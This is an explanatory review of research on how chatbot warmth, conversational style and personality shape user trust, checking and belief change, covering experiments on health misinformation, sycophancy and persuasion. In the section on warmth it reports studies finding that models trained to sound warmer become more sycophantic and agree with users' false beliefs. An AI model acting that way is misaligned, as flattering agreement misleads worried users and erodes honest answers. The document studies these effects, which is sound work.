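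### How the two versions differed

The assistant, called Aida, followed a script the researchers had prepared. Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper article on the study, lists three features that only the more conversational version had. It greeted people and made small talk, referred back to details from the start of the chat, and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if someone were typing. The dialogue was otherwise the same for everyone, so better answers can't explain a difference in trust.

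Both versions were chats, so the experiment tests whether a more conversational style increases trust. It does not compare a chat with a page of text. The comparison is useful to designers because they can remove small talk from a chatbot and keep the chat format.

The more conversational chatbot combined all three features, so any of them could have caused the effect. The typing may well have contributed, because Greussing and colleagues found that people believed correct information about sunscreen more when they watched it appear gradually. Referring back to earlier details may also have made a stock reply seem personal.

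Aida's false claims stayed on the screen for only about eight seconds, which limits how far the results extend to ordinary chatbots. ChatGPT's replies remain on the screen, so a user who feels uneasy about one can reread it.

### Less like a machine, but no more accurate

Liao and Sundar found that people trusted Aida more when it was more conversational. Their abstract gives the direction of this effect but not its size. With about 238 people per version, a difference of roughly 0.18 standard deviations would be statistically significant, so the effect could be small. An increase also doesn't mean that people were convinced. If the average credibility of the ginger claim rose from 1.5 to 1.8 on a 7-point scale, nearly everyone would still have rejected it.

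The researchers attribute the result to the conversational cues weakening the negative machine heuristic, which they define to also include the belief that machines can't detect emotions. According to Век, the cues did not lead people to see Aida as more accurate or objective. So the conversational style seems only to have removed a reason to doubt the chatbot.

It's not obvious why this should make a claim about ginger more convincing, since comparing two cancer treatments doesn't require detecting emotions. Perhaps people think good health advice depends on judging the individual patient, and normally trust a machine less because it can't do that.

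The evidence for the trust effect is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. When Liao and Sundar presented the same experiment at a 2025 conference, their abstract attributed the extra trust to social presence. The two explanations are compatible, because an assistant that feels like someone will also feel less mechanical. But that overlap makes it hard to tell which feeling increases trust, or whether either does. A person who has just exchanged pleasantries with a chatbot will probably call it less mechanical even if their trust has another cause, such as the typing.

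A better test would change the belief directly, by telling some people beforehand that Aida judges individual cases as well as a nurse does. If the explanation is right, small talk should then add little to their trust, because they would have little doubt left to remove.

### Every answer was false

Aida gave only false answers, so the study didn't test whether a more conversational style would raise trust in true answers just as much. The researchers' explanation suggests it would. The Polish results suggest otherwise, but they came from comparing a chat with an article.

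This makes it hard to say how a health chatbot should talk. Век reports that the researchers accept a warm style for writing poems or jokes but consider it risky for health advice. If small talk also raises trust in true answers, a plainer chatbot would lead people to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

Suppose small talk makes 5 more of every 100 readers accept whatever answer they see. If 95% of the chatbot's answers are right, people accept 19 extra correct answers for every extra wrong one. If only 60% are right, the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1. These figures are invented, and they don't account for how much worse it is to refuse chemotherapy than to miss good advice about sleep. Still, they illustrate why an experiment with only false answers can show that the style can do harm, but not whether it does more harm than good.

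### A warning, a required check and an optional check

Liao and Sundar also tested whether people would trust Aida less if they could verify its answers. They divided participants among four conditions, each with both styles.

| Condition | What participants could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | Read the answer | Baseline for comparison |
| Cue only | See a sign about verification, with no working check | Trust about the same as at baseline |
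| Required check | Continue only after clicking a button to check | Lower credibility after checking |
| Optional check | Check or skip | 61 of 122 people checked, and credibility was lower among those who did |

Published descriptions of the cue differ. McVerry describes a small icon warning that the information may be incorrect, while Век describes a "verify this information" button that didn't work. An article in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, *Yapay zekanın samimi tavrı tehlikeli olabilir! Yanlış sağlık bilgilerine güveni artırıyor* (2026), likewise refers to the mere presence of a verification option. If the cue was a warning, the result casts doubt on the standing disclaimers that chatbots display. If it was a button, it might even have reassured people by suggesting that the company has nothing to hide, in which case the result is weak evidence about disclaimers.

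People may have missed the cue. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which only about 42% of people who read a nutrition text labelled as AI-written reported that it had mentioned a source. The cue may also have had an effect too small for the study to find. With about 120 people per condition, a comparison between the cue and no verification would miss a true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation about half the time. A difference of that size is not much smaller than the effect of watching the sunscreen text unfold.

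### What the required check adds

People who choose to check an answer may already doubt it. If so, their low ratings would partly reflect the doubt that led them to click, which could distort the result. Suppose, for example, that half of the participants are inclined to believe a false claim and would rate it 5 out of 7, while the other half doubt it and would rate it 3. Anyone who checks the claim then rates it 2. When everyone has to check, the average falls from 4 to 2.

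If the check were optional and only the doubters clicked the button, their ratings would fall to 2 and the believers' would stay at 5. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that checking lowers ratings by 3 points, although it lowers them by 2 on average. The average rating for the whole group would fall only from 4 to 3.5, because only the people who needed the check least would have used it.

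The required check avoids this problem. The researchers assigned people to it at random and everyone in that group had to click, so doubters and believers were equally likely to check. If credibility was lower in that group than in the group with no verification, the required check must have lowered it. Liao and Sundar's abstract reports the drop for everyone who acted on the verification option, without separating required from optional checks. But judging from the group sizes, about two thirds of those people had no choice, so prior doubt is unlikely to account for a large drop.

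The reason credibility fell is less clear. McVerry writes that the check let users confirm whether evidence supported Aida's answers. Since the answers were false, an accurate check could only show that they lacked support, and people who saw this would be expected to believe them less. Being made to check may also have made users suspicious regardless of the result. To separate these explanations, Aida would have to give some true answers too. A useful check would maintain or increase trust in those answers, whereas general suspicion would lower it.

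The loss of trust may have spread beyond the false claim. In their conference abstract, Liao and Sundar report that checking also weakened the positive machine heuristic and what they call the "Magical AI" heuristic, so people thought less of machines in general. That is useful when an assistant is always wrong, but when it is usually right, one answer that fails a check could make people too suspicious of the next.

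The abstract does not fully support Sundar's description of verification as an "antidote" to the persuasiveness of conversation. A fall in credibility after checking would lower trust in the conversational and plain versions alike. To counter the effect of conversational style in particular, checking would have to narrow the gap in trust between them. The researchers also already knew which answers were wrong, whereas a real assistant would have to identify them itself.

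In daily use, probably fewer people would check than the half who did in Liao and Sundar's study. Those participants believed they were testing a new product, which gave them a good reason to try its buttons. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63, or 19%, had cross-checked what they learned, a lower rate than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey relied on self-reports from a small group and cross-checking takes more effort than clicking a button in the chat.

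However, only 30 of the 63 had followed a chatbot's advice, a lower rate than for the other sources, so people in the survey weren't simply credulous. Some may have skipped checking the answer because they didn't intend to act on it.

### Which personality makes a chatbot credible?

Liao and Sundar treated conversational style as a matter of degree. Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, divided a chatbot's manner into five personality traits and found that some made its answers more credible and others less.

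Researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 three everyday questions: which landmarks to visit in Iceland, how to make garlic lemon spaghetti and what happens in the film *Song of the Sea*. They then had the model rewrite each answer as someone high or low in a particular trait would write it. Each of the 190 participants saw screenshots for one trait, with one question answered in the high version, another in the low version and the third in GPT-4's original wording. Participants rated the answers from 1 to 7 for believability, accuracy, trustworthiness, bias and completeness, and the researchers combined these ratings into one credibility score.

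| Trait | High version | Low version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness (organized, careful) | 5.57 | 3.85 | < .001 |
| Agreeableness (warm, supportive) | 4.83 | 3.81 | < .001 |
| Extraversion (talkative, energetic) | 4.71 | 5.34 | .031 |
| Openness (curious, original) | 4.87 | 5.06 | .372 |
| Neuroticism (anxious, tense) | 4.58 | 5.20 | .015 |

Conscientiousness had by far the largest effect, but much of it may have been justified. The conscientious answers were longer than the careless ones, averaging 208 words against 141, and more informative. The conscientious recipe gave exact measurements and timings, while the careless one advised readers to "chop up a few cloves". Byeon and colleagues had told GPT-4 to keep the facts the same, but it evidently did not. A reader who finds the fuller recipe more complete is right, so the effect isn't evidence that manner alone inflates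 trust.

The result for agreeableness bears more directly on friendliness, but it's unclear whether warmth raised ratings or coldness lowered them. The disagreeable chatbot was detached and sceptical about the film, and readers may have marked it down for that. GPT-4's original wording could have served as a neutral midpoint, but participants didn't consistently place its personality between the two extremes, so the researchers mainly compared the high and low versions.

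Byeon and colleagues had predicted that an extraverted chatbot would seem more credible, but it seemed less credible. The evidence is fairly weak, since the effect no longer met the usual significance threshold (p = .06) when the analysis accounted for how participants perceived all five traits. Even so, the result complicates the findings about Aida, whose small talk sounds more extraverted than conscientious. Small talk may have done little for trust in Aida, or even reduced it, while the typing and the attention to earlier details increased it by more. Alternatively, people may tolerate chattiness better in a conversation about their health than in a recipe. Neither experiment can show which explanation is right.

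The studies also differ in ways that could exaggerate the effects of personality. Byeon and colleagues showed each participant both extremes of a trait within minutes, which makes the contrast more obvious than it would be to someone who uses one chatbot. The participants were mostly under 35 and didn't chat themselves, and none of the questions concerned health or anything else where a mistake could do much harm.

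The neurotic chatbot added worries to each step of the recipe and ended sentences with "okay?" or "right?". Byeon and colleagues therefore recommend that chatbots avoid wording that suggests uncertainty or concern, to stay credible. This is sensible for a spaghetti recipe, but in a health chatbot that may be wrong, it would remove a signal that users need. The researchers also warn that others could use a credible personality to promote poor information.

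## A warm and a neutral chatbot when users can check the answer

Most of the experiments so far asked people how credible an answer seemed. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) instead had people answer questions with a chatbot's help, let them look things up elsewhere, and recorded which web pages they opened. The chatbot's tone was either warm or neutral, and half of its answers were wrong.

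The 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions. The chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones, and the questions it got wrong were chosen at random. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. Participants could ask the chatbot for more information, press a button that opened a Google search, or visit any other website, including other chatbots. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

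The researchers generated the neutral answers first, then had the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, rewrite them in a warm style. The warm version began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Both versions linked to sources.

### What choices and page visits add to ratings

People don't always act on what they believe, so their choices and page visits are better evidence of reliance than their ratings. In an earlier survey of 173 US adults by the same team (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025, *Personality over Precision*), daily users of both ChatGPT and Google leaned towards preferring ChatGPT for being humanlike, even at the risk of misleading information (3.52 out of 5). But nobody in the survey had to give up a correct answer, so it's unclear how many would do so for a more humanlike chatbot.

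People's accounts of their own checking aren't much better evidence. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified what an LLM told them, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. In the chatbot experiment, Yazan and colleagues collected both accounts and logs. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 participants described checking under certain conditions. According to the logs, only 54 opened ordinary websites for just some of the six questions, while 82 did so for all six and 63 for none. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because the second leaves out visits to AI sources, but many people seem to be less selective than they think.

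The logs show only that someone opened a page, not what they read there, and they count a single press of the search button as a visit. A participant who agreed with the chatbot may also not have relied on it, because they could have chosen the elephants after an independent search.

### Did warmth make people accept errors?

When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more often if it was warm. The coefficient for warmth was 0.72 (p = .030). It comes from a logistic regression, which works with the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. To turn the coefficient into a multiplier, raise *e* (about 2.718) to that power:

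*e*^0.72 ≈ 2.05

Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, which isn't the same as doubling the probability. For a participant with average scores on the other measures, the statistical model gives about a 35% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot's error, or odds of about 0.55 (0.35 / 0.65). Multiplying those odds by 2.05 gives 1.13, a probability of 53%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.9 for the multiplier, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

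Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance by making people more likely to side with the chatbot when they are unsure. Their other results make this less convincing.

| Outcome | Coefficient for warmth | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing when the chatbot was wrong | 0.72 | 2.05 | .030 |
| Agreeing when the chatbot was right | 0.66 | 1.93 | .057 |
| Agreeing, all answers together | 0.47 | 1.60 | .077 |
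| Choosing the correct option when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.75 | .347 |

The coefficients for wrong and right answers differ by only 0.06, with a standard error of roughly 0.5, although one p-value is just below .05 and the other just above it. This is no evidence that warmth made people especially likely to accept wrong answers. If warmth had any effect, it probably made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, so they trusted it more but could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Liao and Sundar's assistant was always wrong, so their experiment couldn't have detected this pattern.

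Warmth may also have had no effect. The researchers estimated its effect in eight main models of agreement, accuracy and checking, and only one gave a p-value below .05. If warmth had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about one in three. The tests overlap, so that figure is only a guide. Although the researchers had predicted more agreement, p = .030 only weakly supports a strong conclusion.

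Some of the extra agreement with errors may have come from people who would have been wrong anyway, which could help explain why accuracy did not clearly fall. Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the elephants could still pick another wrong animal. One of the supposed errors was also arguable. The researchers marked 2009 as the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right and 2000 as wrong, but acknowledged that Estonia gave it a legal basis in 2000 and that sources disagreed about this question more than any other.

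Participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7, above the midpoint, and the warm one's at 5.66. The experiment therefore compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a friendlier one, and a curt chatbot might have produced a bigger gap.

In a follow-up study, *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK whether they would approve a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended for an invented city. An assistant then argued against the experts. When it used greetings, praise and emojis, participants' confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale (p = .031), but this difference was no longer significant after adjusting for the length and readability of the replies. Warmth had no detectable effect on the decision (p = .607). In every version, more than half of those who had first approved the budget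 changed their minds. Neither side was right or wrong in this scenario, so the study doesn't test overreliance, but it suggests that a neutral assistant can be quite persuasive.

### Who checked the answer

People were no more likely to open an ordinary website to check the answer when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (coefficient 0.02, p = .922). Some participants checked far more readily than others, but there was essentially no estimated variation between questions. Warmth had no detectable effect on checking (p = .502).

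Trust in chatbots was the strongest measured predictor of whether participants opened an ordinary website. A participant one standard deviation above the average in trust had about 93% lower odds of doing so. Yazan and colleagues describe this as prior trust, but they measured it after the task. Someone who looked up six answers and found three wrong would have good reason to report less trust, so checking may have partly caused the lower trust.

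People also checked more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, and they were much less likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. Again, participants judged the difficulty after answering, so they may well have decided that a question was too hard for the chatbot because they had just rejected its answer.

Other research also suggests that doubt prompts people to check. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* that people were more inclined to verify an answer they doubted, while cues encouraging them to verify made no positive difference. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* checked answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Checking only doubtful answers works for clumsy errors but offers little protection against a false answer that reads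 well.

People probably check less in daily life than they did in the experiment. Participants opened an ordinary website for about 55% of the questions, but they had a search button below the chatbot and had agreed to install software that tracked their browsing. Most people who started the survey dropped out because of the software, so those who stayed may be unusual. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed real conversations with chatbots and found that when users replied to a checkable claim, they asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. The records don't include outside browsing, so the true rate of checking could be higher. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine systems. The students clicked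 on or hovered over references less than a quarter of the time with every system, yet mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

Whether a chatbot's warmth discourages people from checking its answers in health searches is still an open question. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, had 57 people search for health information with one of two assistants. They consider an assistant's persona a promising way to influence how often people use its source pages. But their two personas differed in both warmth and formality, so the study can't separate the effects of these traits.

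### Another AI or an ordinary website?

Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate (p = .008), while visiting ordinary websites made no detectable difference (p = .663). Yazan and colleagues therefore suggest that people could check a chatbot's answer with another AI.

The evidence doesn't fully support this advice. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate (p < .001), but a given person did no better on the questions where they used more sources than usual (p = .978). If a second AI corrected people's mistakes, the within-person comparison should have shown it. Perhaps the people who consult several AIs are simply better at this kind of task. The benefit was also clear only when the first chatbot was right (p = .019), not when it was wrong (p = .329), so a second AI may have reassured people about correct answers more than it helped them notice wrong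 ones.

Ordinary websites did poorly partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They looked for topics on which online sources conflict, and gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from the search results. A participant who searched would often have found a page that repeated the chatbot's mistake. A search about whether ginger works better than chemotherapy should be more useful, because reputable medical sources agree on the answer.

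### When warmth makes the chatbot itself less accurate

The warm and neutral chatbots gave the same answers, so the experiment tested only how tone affects users. In a real product, making a chatbot friendlier can also change what it says.

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite its replies in a warmer tone while keeping the meaning. They trained five LLMs on the rewritten conversations and compared them with the original models on factual and medical questions. The warmer models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which must be for particular models and conditions.

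The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that the Earth is flat. Agreeing with a user's mistake is called sycophancy. It matters for health because worried people often already have a theory about what is wrong with them.

To test whether the training itself was to blame, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. This suggests that warmth was the cause, but Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on a larger set of similar conversations, once with the original tone and once with a warm one. The table shows how many medical exam questions the models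 then got right.

| Model | Before training | After training, original tone | After training, warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 58% | 59% |

Almost all of the loss occurred without any change of tone. Shi and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch between casual conversations and exam questions. Both teams could be right, because their experiments differed. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations, and at least two of their models were small, whereas the cold-style comparison covered only larger models. Heavy retraining may damage a small model whatever its tone, while lighter retraining may harm a large model mainly when it adds warmth.

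Shi and colleagues also found that accuracy can fall without retraining, when a model is only instructed to be warm. GPT-4o-mini's score on trivia questions fell from 73% to 62%. The same instruction lowered Llama's score in medical reasoning from 43% to 22% but raised its score in mathematics from 39% to 65%. So warmth doesn't always make a model less accurate, and a developer would have to test each model on the kinds of questions its users will ask. The models in both studies are well behind current ones, which may respond differently.

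The two effects of warmth, more errors and greater acceptance of answers, could add up. Suppose a neutral health chatbot gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong, and warmth adds 7 errors, about the average that Ibrahim and colleagues found. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues implies that an average participant accepts 35% of wrong answers and 75% of right ones from the neutral chatbot, and 53% and 85% from the warm one. These rates come from six deliberately tricky questions, and the difference between the two chatbots may be partly chance, so the results are only illustrative.

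| | Wrong answers per 100 | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 20 | 7 | 60 |
| Warm chatbot, equally accurate | 20 | 11 | 68 |
| Warm chatbot, less accurate | 27 | 14 | 62 |

If warmth affects only the users, they accept 8 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones, which might be worthwhile when the errors are minor. If it also makes the chatbot less accurate, they accept twice as many wrong answers as before and only 2 more right ones.

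## Tailored dialogue compared with a fixed text in changing beliefs

Unlike an article, a chatbot can reply to what the user writes and fit its case to that user. The experiments with identical wording left out both features, because everyone got the same answer. Most chatbots combine the two, but researchers can separate them. They can study tailoring without turn-taking by writing a single message for one reader, or turn-taking with little tailoring by using a scripted chat that takes everyone through the same points.

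Most studies of this kind measure how far people change their minds, not how credible they find an answer. A change of mind doesn't necessarily show inflated trust, because someone who gives up a false theory after reading good evidence against it has responded sensibly, even if an article would have persuaded them less. A dialogue may be more persuasive because it contains more facts, answers the person's objection or holds their attention longer. It inflates trust only if it makes its claims seem better founded than they are.

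### A dialogue against a list of facts

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with US adults, who were surveyed within two weeks of two shootings: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis covered people who already suspected a conspiracy, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second. Each person described what they thought had happened, an LLM summarised the description, and the person rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the summary was true.

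Some participants then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Google's Gemini, which had instructions to argue them out of the theory. Others read a list of 15 fact-checked statements about the event. A third group chatted with Gemini about whether cats or dogs make better companions. The dialogue about the theory lowered belief in it by 5.60 points more than the list did in the Trump experiment (p = .004) and by 6.48 points more in the Kirk experiment (p < .001).

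The list was a weak comparison, though. The dialogue lowered belief by 6.95 and 7.48 points more than the chat about pets did, so the list can have lowered it by only about 1 point. The list gave everyone the same facts about the event, whereas Gemini argued against each person's own theory. The gap between the dialogue and the list therefore combines the effects of turn-taking, tailoring and an intention to persuade.

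Extra facts probably don't explain the gap in the Trump experiment, because the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives at the time. Gemini used facts and reasoning less than LLMs had in dialogues about older conspiracy theories, and it more often urged caution while so little was known.

The Trump result is less certain because some participants dropped out. In that experiment, 32 people left during the dialogue and nobody left while reading the list. The researchers cautiously counted the dropouts as unmoved, but their worst-case analysis could not rule out that the dialogue's advantage over the list came from differences in who stayed. The Kirk result held up under the same analysis.

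Neither experiment clearly showed that the dialogue raised trust in the official explanation more than the list did. If talking to an AI made people generally more deferential, that trust should have risen. Instead, participants seem to have become less sure of their own theory.

### Tailoring without the turns

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) compared a dialogue with a single tailored message. They asked 903 US adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Some then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while others received one message that the model had written about their theory. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 points after the message, and 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic.

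The message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. So the back-and-forth might account for anywhere from none of the dialogue's effect to about two fifths of it. More people dropped out of the dialogue group (5.1%) than the message group (0.8%). When the researchers assumed that dropouts had not changed their beliefs, the message had about 82% of the dialogue's effect.

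By the same measure, the list of facts about the shootings had only 13% to 19% of the dialogue's effect. This suggests that the list did worse mainly because it didn't address the reader's theory, rather than because the reader couldn't reply. But this compares different studies, and the list wasn't written to persuade. Neither study included a general article rebutting the same theory, which would have been the obvious test.

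In another experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature of the dialogue at a time.

| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
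| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence did clearly worse than the standard one. The AI that aimed to inform made much less effort to build rapport but was about as effective, which counts against the idea that friendliness produced most of the effect. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard version's effect, so it could easily have missed a modest contribution from rapport.

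When the AI gave no evidence, it still told people that their theory was false, using stories and appeals to feeling. Belief fell by about 2.4 points more than after the irrelevant chat in the other experiment. This difference is a rough estimate of how far a chatbot can move people just by disagreeing with them, and it is the closest these experiments come to measuring unearned credibility. It is small compared with the effect of evidence, though the two experiments used different models.

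The dialogues also worked better on people who trusted AI more. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, belief fell by about 2.1 points more for each extra point on a 7-point trust scale. It still fell by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust, so Costello, Pennycook and Rand conclude that trust helps but isn't necessary. But trust and evidence aren't really rival explanations, because a fact persuades only someone who accepts it, and participants who didn't look up the AI's claims had to take its word for them.

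### Two political studies that seem to disagree

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that conversation with an LLM was more persuasive than a fixed message. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after an LLM tried to persuade them. In two of the experiments, some people read a 200-word message from the LLM instead of talking to it. Conversation changed opinions by 2.94 percentage points more than the message with GPT-4o (41% more in relative terms) and by 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5 (52% more).

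However, most people can read 200 words in about a minute, while the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and so had room for more facts. The researchers found that each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, a conversation would need 10 to 12 more claims than the message to explain the whole advantage, but the average conversation in the study contained only 5.6 claims. Extra facts therefore probably explain only part of the advantage, unless GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 made far more claims than the average model.

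Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage. They had GPT-4 try to change US adults' views on immigration (1,862 people) and on political topics in schools (1,819 people). It did so in one of four ways:

- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation that gave arguments
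- a six-turn motivational interview, which draws out a person's own reasons for changing their mind

The researchers expected persuasion to increase in that order. Instead, the two messages and the argumentative conversation had similar effects, and the interview was often the weakest. The typical change was 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

They also checked that the content was comparable by having an LLM summarize each text's main argument in one sentence. The summaries overlapped closely across the four approaches. This makes the comparison fairer than one between a short message and a long conversation, although texts with the same main argument can still contain different numbers of facts.

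The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more. The effects in their experiments were small, so if conversation had also been 41% to 52% more persuasive there, it would have added only about 1 to 2 points. They could have missed an advantage that large, though probably not one of 3 points.

### Knowing the person and answering the objection

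Both political studies found that information about the person added little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that also included details such as age and party. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points, compared with 9.4 points for the conversations as a whole. No method of personalization added more than 1 point. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, the tailored message did no better than the generic one.

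*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side. It found that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate more to politicians who used such messages. But a liberal may call a liberal message persuasive because they already agree with it, so these ratings don't show that anyone changed their mind.

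The unpersonalized models in the UK experiments could still respond to every message a participant sent, so the gain of 0.43 points measures only the benefit of knowing more about the person in advance. This evidence suggests that the fear of chatbots exploiting personal profiles is somewhat overstated, at least for the profiles tested so far, but it doesn't show how much having their own objections answered changes people's beliefs.

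### The same case as an article or a chat

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (2026), Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues tried to keep the content the same in both formats. Just before the 2024 US presidential election, they gave 5,432 registered voters either AI-written material rebutting election rumours or material on other topics. The material came as an article or through a chatbot that drew on the article. Participants then read real news stories containing the rumours, such as one about dead people on the voter rolls in New Mexico.

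The rebuttals lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10 with both formats combined, and by 0.20 points when the researchers asked again after the election. The researchers report that articles performed comparably to the chatbot, although they had predicted that the chatbot would do better.

This is weak evidence that the formats are equal. The researchers assigned about nine in ten people to the chatbot, leaving only 624 in the article group. Judging from the published standard error and the group sizes, the margin of error on the difference between formats is about 0.33 points either way, as large as the effect. In the chatbot group, 31% sent fewer than three messages, so many people barely had a dialogue. This low participation could have hidden an advantage of dialogue for those who did engage, but it is also a drawback of a format that requires people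 to take part.

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the facts more tightly by presenting the same five arguments and supporting facts about recycling or public transport as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. Participants rated the chatbot best, and it made the topic seem more important to them. Since the facts were the same, the format must have contributed something, although the wording and the time people spent could still have differed.

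Participants were poor judges of how much they had learned. Those who played the game felt they had learned less than the essay readers felt they had, but they scored higher on a quiz a day later. If the same is true of chatbots, a person who feels well informed after a conversation may not know more than someone who read a leaflet.

### Vaccination: a leaflet did as well as a chatbot

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with a text that health services already use. HPV is a virus that can cause cervical and other cancers. The trial involved 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK whose children had not received the vaccine, or who weren't sure whether they had. For at least three minutes, some parents read government information and others talked to GPT-4o, which had been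 given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. A control group saw nothing.

| Material | Effect on intention to vaccinate, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Government information | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.70 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Chatbot, short conversational replies | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.49 |

The usual chatbot and the leaflet had about the same effect, even though the chatbot could address each parent's main objection. After 45 days, only the leaflet still had a detectable effect on intentions. None of the materials increased the number of parents who reported having their child vaccinated.

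The more conversational chatbot had the smallest effect, which fits poorly with the idea that a chatty style is persuasive in itself. But it wrote fewer than half as many words as the usual chatbot (373 against 821), and the confidence intervals overlap. In *Just the Facts*, halving the length of the replies did not detectably reduce the effect, perhaps because even the shorter dialogues there contained about 590 words.

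A change in belief after a dialogue is weak evidence about the effect of the format unless it is compared with the change after reading a fixed text. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 149 US students used ChatGPT to evaluate information about flu vaccination and climate change. Their misconceptions about the vaccine fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on a 7-point scale. The study had no control group, so some of that fall might have come from answering the same questions twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

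Telling students that ChatGPT was either more or less credible had no effect on their beliefs or attitudes. Support for climate action rose even though misconceptions about climate change stayed the same.

### What gives dialogue its advantage

The advantage of dialogue tends to shrink as the fixed text comes closer to offering the same case.

| Study | How the fixed text compared with the dialogue | Did the dialogue do better? |
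|---|---|---|
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues | General facts, not tailored | Yes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Much shorter | Yes |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Tailored, but a single message | Perhaps slightly |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Same minimum time, different content | No |
| Argyle and colleagues | Similar main arguments | No clear difference |
| Linegar and colleagues | Same core content | No clear difference, but imprecise |
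| Alavi and colleagues | Same five facts | Yes, in ratings and perceived importance |

This pattern suggests that most of the advantage comes from the dialogue's content rather than its format. The studies differ in topic and outcome as well as content, so the pattern is only a rough guide. The last row shows that a chat can make a stronger impression even when the facts are the same.

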